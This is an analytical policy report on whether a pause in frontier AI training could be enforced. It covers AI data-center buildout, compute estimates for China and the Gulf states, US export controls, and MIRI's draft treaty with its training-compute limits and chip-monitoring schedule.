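| Largest estimated training run | About 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, 2025); newer runs may be larger | Grok 5, in training in 2026; compute undisclosed |
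| Developers at about GPT-4's scale | Three, with one at half its estimated compute | At least five; more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025 | No public count |
| Capex of the four largest spenders | Roughly $140 billion | About $725 billion planned | McKinsey estimate for all companies worldwide: $5.2 trillion on data centers by 2030 |

Epoch AI's count of more than 30 models uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. Developers that have passed GPT-4 itself include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Developers publish no compute figures for most recent models, so the largest run of 2026 may be much larger than Grok 4's. Neither column covers all hardware, since the list by Pilz and colleagues misses most systems from the earlier years and Epoch AI leaves out most sites below 100 MW.

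### Announced capacity and built capacity

Companies announce sites long before the sites operate, and their statements about existing sites can also mislead. When Colossus 2 was approaching its first 200 MW, Bisnow reported that a gigawatt might be possible three months later. Epoch AI's estimate for the site was still 239 MW in January 2026, three months after the first cluster started, and reached 946 MW in June, about eight months after the start.

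In its prospectus, SpaceX put the "nameplate" compute of its data centers at 1.0 GW at the end of March 2026. This is the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each can draw, which SpaceX notes is not actual consumption. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Memphis sites total 830 MW in early April. The difference is within Epoch AI's margin of error, but installed chips do not always run. At Colossus in September 2025, xAI had removed some of the old cooling equipment before a new substation was connected, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of working capacity by about a quarter until November. Skidmore notes that it is unclear how much of the Memphis capacity has electricity.

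Plans for later years are more doubtful. SpaceX expects about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and another 10 GW in 2027, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*. The broker puts the cost of a gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion, so 10 GW would cost $300 billion to $500 billion. SpaceX plans to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the last quarter of 2026. At that rate it could pay for only three to five gigawatts a year, and it would still have to find the land, power and chips.

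Stargate also has a gap between planned and working capacity. Quartz reports about 7 GW planned toward a target of 10 GW. In Shackelford County, next to Abilene, Epoch AI found that none of the planned 2 GW was working in 2026, with completion projected for late 2028.

But some large promises appear roughly accurate. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) reported Musk's December 2025 statement that a third building would bring xAI's compute to almost 2 GW. Epoch AI projects about 1.9 GW at the two Memphis sites by early 2027. An announcement is therefore weak evidence about next quarter's compute, and anyone enforcing a pause would need to know what is running now.

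### Larger sites and larger runs

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, even though the company had more hardware by then. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI had found that post-training, especially training models to reason through problems step by step, improved them more per FLOP than a larger initial run did. Scaling up post-training also took less time, which mattered because competitors were close behind. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary. It thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would come to need much more compute and new sites would supply the hardware.

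The largest known training runs also grew more slowly than the largest sites. Training Grok 4 took about 24 times the estimated compute used for GPT-4. When xAI released Grok 4, the largest site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, 38 times as many as GPT-4's cluster. Companies used the rest of their hardware for experiments and serving customers, and some rented it out.

The GPT-5 case has two consequences for a pause. First, a limit on total training compute may not stop a developer from releasing a clearly better model, especially if post-training counts separately or not at all. Second, a new gigawatt site is evidence that its user could train a very large model, but inspectors would need information from inside the building to know whether it is doing so.

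### What this means for a limit at GPT-4's level

In March 2023 the letter's limit was at the frontier, so a lab that accepted it would have given up only its next model. By 2026 the same limit was far below the models the leading labs were selling. A lab that accepted it could have kept selling those models but would have had to stop training their successors. At least five developers would have had to stop, along with the developers of many other models in Epoch AI's count.

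A pause would also be much harder to check. A training run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days, at 40% utilization, now needs about 2,400 of the GB200 chips at Colossus 2. They fit in 34 racks and draw about 5 MW, half of the 10 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten consider the limit for reliable detection by satellite. Abilene could do more than 160 such runs at once. Watching only the largest sites would not be enough, because an ordinary data center could complete one of these runs in a few months.

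A limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute used to train Grok 4, would avoid this problem. A 100-day run of that size needs about 146,000 H100-equivalents and about 120 MW of computing equipment, so the site would be large enough to find from the air. But at 33% utilization, two of the largest sites, Abilene and Colossus 2, would reach the limit in 17 and 12 days, so inspectors who visited once a month could miss an entire run.

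## State-backed compute in the Gulf, Europe and China

Abilene and Colossus 2 are both in the United States, so one government could send inspectors to both. In 2023, all three developers with models at about GPT-4's scale were American. Since then, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, the European Union and China have all put state money or state-owned companies behind large AI sites. Whether a pause now needs more governments to take part depends mostly on who runs the chips there and who can cut off the supply of new ones.

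### Stargate UAE

OpenAI and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced Stargate UAE in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi* reports that G42 pays for the project, that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and that Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

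News reports often mix up three sizes. The whole UAE campus is planned to reach 5 GW, the Stargate cluster within it is planned at 1 GW, and the cluster's first phase is 200 MW. In June 2026, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* gave the third quarter as the expected date for the first phase. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that it was still only nearly finished. Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* reports that G42 had no confirmed dates for the rest of the cluster or for the campus.

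*Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives $30 billion as the cost of the 5 GW campus, but at Epoch AI's typical $29 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for only the 1 GW cluster.

Even the 200 MW first phase would matter to a pause. With chips like those in the first Colossus 2 cluster, it would have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, it could perform more than 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

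The chips need American export licenses. The Decoder reports that an agreement with the Trump administration lets the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced AI chips a year in return for building equivalent infrastructure in the United States. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. At Colossus 2's power draw per chip, 35,000 chips would use about 70 MW.

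Control of the Abu Dhabi site is therefore divided. OpenAI and Oracle decide what the chips compute, and the US government can give orders to both companies and refuse further export licenses. The UAE controls the land, the electricity and physical access. The US government would not need Emirati permission to stop OpenAI from training there, but its inspectors would need it to enter the site.

The UAE would have reasons to resist a long pause. Its state investment fund MGX has a stake in the American Stargate project, and in November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC agreed to run planning and production on OpenAI's models, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Work on the UAE's Stargate site also continued through a war, an executive of a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March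 2026, and in April Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a threatening video that included footage of Stargate, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026).

### Saudi Arabia and the European Union

Saudi Arabia's project is at an earlier stage. Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, announced in May 2025 that it would build 1.9 GW of data centers by 2030 with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon. Nvidia agreed to supply hundreds of thousands of chips. These are targets, and the export authorization of November 2025 allowed Humain only 35,000 GB300-equivalents, the same number as G42. Those chips would fill less than 4% of the planned capacity.

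The European Commission announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025, proposing four or five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund. By June it had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. The public hardware already running is much smaller. JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly equal to H100s and would need four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe will own around 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031. Even so, a single gigafactory could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month, so European governments would have to enforce a rule at that level.

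### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of world AI compute range from 5% to about 15%, largely because analysts count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, a figure that excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total. That implies China has roughly 2 million, or 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide.

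*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and reaches 2.8 million, or 14%. A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated nearly the same number from how much compute Chinese models need. The newsletter still claims to be right only within an order of magnitude.

| | H100-equivalents, around the end of 2025 | 90% range |
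|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **China, total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |
| **OpenAI, all compute it uses** | **1.74 million** | **1.25–2.19 million** |

The Chinese rows are ChinaTalk's estimates and the OpenAI row is Epoch AI's.

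China's production of AI chips is growing from a low base. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. On paper, these equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor. About 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

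American export controls have cut off China's supply of one Nvidia chip after another. Nvidia sold China its A100 until October 2022, then versions with slower links between chips until October 2023, then the much weaker H20 until April 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export the stronger H200 to China.

Renting compute abroad was the largest gap, and Washington moved to close it on November 19, 2026, with a Commerce Department rule. The rule requires licenses for certain overseas data centers that sell large amounts of advanced compute to companies based in China. Some operators that already serve these companies must get permission by February 17, 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

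The Chinese state deliberately builds compute ahead of demand. Tao (2025) reports in *China's AI compute centers* that more than 30 cities are developing AI compute centers, which local governments subsidize. She cites an official total of 788 EFLOPS (788 billion billion 16-bit operations per second) in June 2025, about the capacity of 800,000 H100s. The article also includes a market forecast of 2,782 EFLOPS by 2028, an amount Nvidia ships in under two months at its 2026 rate. But inspectors would find dozens of medium-sized centers harder to monitor than a few giant ones.

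### Does OpenAI have more hardware than China?

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including the Berkeley statistician William Fithian, proposed a "hardwired" pause, in which factories would make only chips that cannot train models. Fithian argues in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that nobody could easily cheat at the scale needed to advance the frontier, and adds that "the entire country of China has less hardware than OpenAI does."

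OpenAI rents nearly all the hardware it uses, so a fair comparison has to include what Chinese companies rent. On that basis the claim was probably wrong at the end of 2025, when the median estimates were 2.8 million for China and 1.74 million for OpenAI. Without the compute Chinese companies rent, China had about 1.8 million, roughly level with OpenAI. OpenAI was clearly ahead only if smuggled chips are also excluded.

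ChinaTalk suggests that long-distance delays make the rented chips unsuitable for large training runs, which would be a reason to leave them out of its count. But The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, rents compute for training and prefers overseas providers.

By late 2026 the claim that OpenAI had more compute than China had become plausible. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute during the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its capacity also tripled, it would end the year with about 5 million H100-equivalents. Adding Huawei's 2026 output to China's 2.8 million gives 3.7 million, not counting imports, output from other Chinese chipmakers or new rentals. But at the top of ChinaTalk's range, China would still be ahead.

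The comparison also supports a weaker conclusion than Fithian draws. He says GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of 2026, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If those were GB200s, they amount to 250,000 H100-equivalents, about a seventh of the compute inside China. So a country with less hardware than OpenAI could still have enough for a secret run of that size. Fithian's stronger point is that China would find it difficult to hide a seventh of its AI chips for months.

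### The objection that China would take the lead

If one country restrained its developers, training could move abroad or a rival country could overtake it. Whether training could move depends on how the rule is written. A limit on data centers in the United States would leave OpenAI free to train in Abu Dhabi, while a limit on American companies would still apply to OpenAI there. Foreign developers are harder to restrict. Moonshot, for example, has increased its efforts to rent compute in Europe, according to The Business Times.

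The second problem dominates the American debate. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so every month matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts a version of this argument. In a September 2026 essay calling for the industry to pace frontier development, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, therefore wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more capable one).

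But nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian infers that the real answer is "the larger, the better," in which case the condition for slowing down will never be met.

Others reply that China cannot simply carry on alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow," in which China accepts a lag in compute and models for about ten years while it builds up its chip industry. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* stresses that Chinese developers stay close only with American help. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have fewer advances to follow.

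### ChinaTalk's estimate of a slowdown

An analysis that ChinaTalk published in December 2026 tries to quantify that reply. It estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American models. The first figure rests mainly on Epoch AI's comparison of public releases. The second starts from work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. Past scaling suggests that this advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, and the institute estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

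A ChinaTalk article argues that the benefit of following is somewhat larger, because Chinese labs also learn which methods work, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, and may steal secrets. The article calls all this "drafting," after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader.

In the first of his two scenarios, the United States restricts what its labs can use, for example their compute or their use of AI to automate research. He concludes that this would cost part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last. His figures can illustrate the point. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth a little over three months:

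lead without drafting ≈ 3.25 months × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

Halving American compute would then cut the 13-month lead to just under 10 months. If Chinese labs still recovered 6.5 months by drafting, about 3 months of real lead would remain. Cutting American compute by three-quarters would leave no real lead, unless Chinese labs also had less to draft on.

In the second scenario, labs could keep building but would have to test new models for longer before release. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities would grow as fast as before. If American labs held back each model for six more months, Chinese labs would have to wait six more months to learn from it. The true gap between them would stay about the same or possibly widen.

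These estimates are fragile, and the author says the evidence on distillation is scarce. American labs often keep their best models internal for months, so he would add about two months to the lead that public releases suggest. New safeguards may already be reducing distillation. Anthropic reports that distillers collect 90 to 99% less data, though it expects them to find ways around its defenses. Delaying a release also does not stop spies or the spread of research ideas.

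The 16-to-1 ratio, which matters most, compares leading labs, although 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries. For whole countries, Tao cites a gap of about five to one, which by the formula above amounts to only seven or eight months even without drafting. A Chinese government that pooled the country's chips could therefore get much closer than its separate labs can. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, such concentration is difficult because Chinese companies compete so hard with one another.

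Neither scenario is a pause. If American labs stopped training for a year and China did not, Chinese developers could use the released models to close most of a six-month gap, but would then have to advance without a leader to follow. The main uncertainty is whether they could do so quickly, and the ChinaTalk figures do not settle it.

### Is American leverage fading?

The opposing view is that chip controls no longer hold China back. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12 to 14 months to about two or three. Muhammad Amir of Deakin University makes the political case in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Within a year of Washington tightening chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips for a Huawei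 phone. Amir argues that AI, unlike a nuclear program, depends on knowledge and talent spread around the world, so neither Washington nor Beijing could trust a freeze it could not verify.

Amir is right that export controls cannot recall finished models. The phone chip is weaker evidence about frontier training, because a phone needs one processor and a training run needs hundreds of thousands of far larger ones with scarce memory. Asia Society's estimate of a two- or three-month gap also conflicts with Epoch AI's average of about seven months. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since the gap between chatbots can be small while the gap in compute is large.

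The first weeks of the November rule suggest that Washington still has influence. People familiar with Moonshot told reporters that its usual six months between major releases could become twelve or more if it lost all overseas compute. Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot has denied that its last model owed its performance to distillation. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is the critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

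### Which governments can decide alone

The United States can still stop most frontier training by itself. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and US companies run many of their sites abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Amir notes that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, so the order took effect worldwide. The United States also has leverage over the chip supply, because TSMC in Taiwan depends on equipment from the United States and its allies, as the AI Futures Project points out.

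Besides the United States, China is the only country with developers close to the frontier and a large chip industry of its own, so a pause meant to bind everyone needs both governments. The 2023 letter's demand for a pause by "all key actors" already required this. If a country refused, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany could slow it by withholding chips or machinery, but Fithian says imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

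A pause would also need the help of the Gulf states and the European Union, mainly to admit inspectors and prevent chip transfers. For now, none of them could train at the frontier for long without American chips. Each delivery weakens that dependence, because refusing new export licenses does not disable chips already installed. If the UAE received its full 500,000 chips a year for two years, and they matched the GB200, it would hold about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk found inside China at the end of 2025.

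## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

Export licenses govern only future deliveries, so a lasting pause also needs rules for the chips that companies and governments already own. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty that starts with those chips, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The draft goes much further than the 2023 letter, which MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. The treaty is meant to stop progress toward AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues expect that this could take decades.

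The treaty would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips and review training runs. Scher and colleagues think a halt must eventually cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

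### The limits on training

The draft treaty bans training any new model with more than 10²⁴ total FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission, and the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must then both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

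The third limit, 10²³ FLOP, applies to post-training, including further training of models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop anyone from improving them much.

The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about one-twentieth of GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster that reportedly trained GPT-4 would have reached the limit in four and a half days. At the same utilization, Colossus 2 at its November 2026 size would need about 35 minutes. The 2023 letter would have allowed new models up to GPT-4's level, but the treaty would ban a new model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's limit is the lowest of those Koopmanschap and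 Barten collected.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore set a numerical limit below the level at which they expect danger and left room for better methods. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog, where the driver should brake because they can't see the edge.

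The treaty would leave existing models in use. It would also allow exceptions in areas such as self-driving cars and medicine, some of which could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

### Why the plan starts from installed chips

The treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The cluster limit helps enforce the training limit, because 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The August 2025 draft set the cluster limit at eight H100s.

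Scher and colleagues argue that governments would need to find existing chips as well as track new ones, even though factories are producing chips so fast that the existing stock will soon be a small share of the total. They reason that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, whatever their share. If inspectors missed 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 200,000 would remain untracked, about as many chips as Colossus had in early 2025. Nvidia's expected shipments for 2026 would more than double the stock, and missing 1% would then leave over 400,000 untracked.

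Large sites make the search easier. Peter Barnett, who wrote the treaty with three others, reports in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers. He adds that the absolute number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly, especially in smaller countries. A new gigawatt site does little harm to tracking because inspectors already know where it is, but spreading the same number of chips over a thousand small buyers would do much more. Barnett recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips in large data centers.

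A voluntary register would be easier to agree on, but Scher and colleagues expect it to fail because each government would suspect the other of hiding chips. Inspectors also cannot check what a chip is doing until they have found it.

### The order in which chips come under monitoring

The plan deals with the largest clusters first, because they can break the limit fastest and are the easiest to find. The table shows the schedule from an appendix to the treaty. Its times are based on 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, which make a cluster 2.5 times as fast as it would be with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization.

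| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

On the first day, owners of covered clusters must report them to their own governments, and domestic and foreign inspectors go to the major data centers to make sure no chips leave. Authorities have until day 10 to find clusters of more than 1,000 chips, using sales records and interviews with equipment suppliers. They have until day 100 to find clusters of more than 100 chips, and about another year and a half to find the smallest covered ones.

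The monitoring deadlines roughly match the time clusters need to reach the limit. A cluster of 100 chips has 100 days to come under monitoring and would need 117 days to reach the limit. The match is loose because each deadline covers a tenfold range of cluster sizes, and the larger clusters in each range would reach the limit much sooner.

The treaty text also conflicts with this schedule. Article V gives each country 120 days to locate, list and consolidate all its covered clusters, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest. The longer period seems more realistic, since Scher and colleagues say finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

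Large data centers would stay in place under their current owners, with cameras and inspectors added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move into larger monitored sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The US government could take property for this purpose if it paid compensation. After that, each country would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

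Scher and colleagues expect most chips, but not most clusters, to come under monitoring quickly. They base this on a statistical distribution fitted to Pilz and colleagues' list of supercomputers. That list misses most systems and is probably least complete for small clusters, so bringing small clusters under monitoring, which takes longest, could be a larger task than they expect.

### New chips and new research

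Under Article VI, the Coalition Technical Body would track every new AI chip from the factory to its installation in a monitored site. Tracking would cover the processor, the high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging and assembly. Any factory where tracking is impossible would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think tracking is feasible because probably only two or three plants support TSMC's five-nanometer process, which is used to make most AI chips.

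Only countries that join the treaty could easily buy AI chips. Rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave. The council may also cap the yearly output of AI chips to keep countries from stockpiling them for use after withdrawal. Halting production would reduce the risk of smuggling, but Scher and colleagues rejected it because the world would lose the benefits of new chips for running existing models.

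The draft treaty would let chips at monitored sites run existing models but not train large new ones. Training needs much faster communication between chips than running a model does, so one way to enforce this is to slow the links between groups of chips. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues call verification research "nascent" and expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. The treaty's promise that businesses can keep using their chips therefore depends partly on unfinished technology.

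A limit on compute would not stay effective for long if methods kept improving, so the treaty also bans research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Inspectors would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier models, which may be few enough to watch. But a small team using ordinary hardware and a completely different approach would be much harder to notice.

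### Stages and enforcement

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, and they describe one hypothetical path in six stages. It starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, the two governments exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and the locations of their data centers, and give notice of large training runs. They negotiate the limits and test verification in the third stage, and the full treaty takes effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for making superintelligence safe and then building it.

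A country that suspects cheating could ask for an inspection of a particular site. If the whole council agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. As council members, the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. For such cases, the treaty relies on the two governments' own intelligence services, which would receive everything the Coalition Technical Body collects.

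The treaty provides for sanctions and visa bans against violators and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. A country with credible evidence of a violation could act without waiting for the council, which would review the action afterwards. These rules would also apply to countries that never joined. A country that leaves would have to give a year's notice and give up or disable its covered clusters during that year.

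Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack and the American and Israeli airstrikes of June 2025, all on Iran's nuclear program, as precedents. Iran is much weaker than the United States and Israel. A strike on Chinese or American data centers would risk war between nuclear powers, so the threat of one is more credible against other countries than against the two with the most compute.

The treaty also leaves existing chips intact, so there would be little time to react if a major power openly broke it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips still in place, a gigawatt site could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour, although a dangerously large run would take longer. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good monitoring and a willingness to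 enforce the rules would be enough.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's paper starts from the same treaty and lists 15 developments that could make it unworkable. He groups them into loss of control over hardware, erosion of the training limit, creation of catastrophically dangerous models, and loss of political feasibility, and rates how easily governments could reverse each development. The buildout contributes directly to some of them and little or nothing to others. Barnett does not make this comparison, so the middle column is an inference.

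| Development | Part played by the buildout | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Direct, when chips go to many places | Difficult to reverse |
| Algorithmic progress continues | Indirect, through compute for experiments | Almost impossible |
| Training spreads over many small sites | Little; it depends mainly on new methods | Difficult |
| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Indirect, by supplying the compute | Almost impossible |
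| Society comes to depend on AI | Direct, through investment and wider use | Difficult |
| AI companies gain political influence | Partial, through the companies' growing wealth | Reversible |
| States refuse international verification | Little | Reversible |

Only four of the 15 count as reversible: company influence, refusal of verification, methods to defeat the monitoring of chips, and a lack of deterrence. Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse: algorithmic progress, new approaches to AI that need less compute, and the development, release or independent spread of a dangerous model. None of these concerns hardware. Governments can, with effort, find and move chips, but they cannot make researchers forget a better method or prove that every copy of a model is gone.

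Barnett's table rates losing track of chips as difficult to reverse, but he writes in the text that their widespread proliferation might be "effectively irreversible." He gives no method for the ratings, so they are informed judgments.

The political changes are harder to separate from the buildout. Barnett expects AI to become part of the economy, the military and daily life, which would make any restriction more visibly disruptive. Investors in data centers are also counting on models to keep improving. He expects company leaders, who believe in the technology and stand to gain from it, to lobby against restrictions, perhaps with persuasive AI of their own. He rates this influence as reversible but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. The two reinforce each other, since a voter who uses an AI assistant every day is likely to be more receptive to the company that provides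 it.

Barnett sees no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act now to track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated and share information with one another, none of which requires a pause.

### How algorithmic progress lowers the limit

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Dividing by that factor each year gives the limit that would keep the same capability out of reach:

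limit after *t* years = 10²⁴ ÷ (yearly factor)ᵗ

| Years of progress | Limit at 3-fold a year | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Limit at 60-fold a year | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 × 10²² | 12 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes |

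Under the lower estimate, the largest unmonitored cluster could reach the new limit in under three months after two years of progress. To restore the original time of two years, governments would have to cut the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster to a ninth, or fewer than two H100s. After a few more years, the rule would apply to ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues say nobody should want to monitor. Under the higher estimate, the limit would fall close to 10²² FLOP after one year, although that pace is unlikely to last three.

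By the same arithmetic, the treaty's limit is less strict than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, 2.8 years of progress make up for a 21-fold difference in compute. A training run at the limit could therefore have produced a model about as capable as the original GPT-4 by the end of 2025.

Algorithmic progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who lowered the limit on training compute on a fixed schedule could miss such a jump, which is one reason they give for restricting research as well.

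This erosion would continue even if companies stopped building data centers, because researchers could keep using their existing chips to look for better methods. More compute probably speeds it up, since companies use most of their research compute for experiments.

### Where detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain possible as limits fall, because inspectors know where the chips are or which factories they come from. Finding hidden chips fails first, when the limit reaches roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because smaller sites are hard to detect.

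They give this breaking point as the size of a facility, but the usual formula converts it into a training run. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days perform:

10,000 × 989 trillion × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

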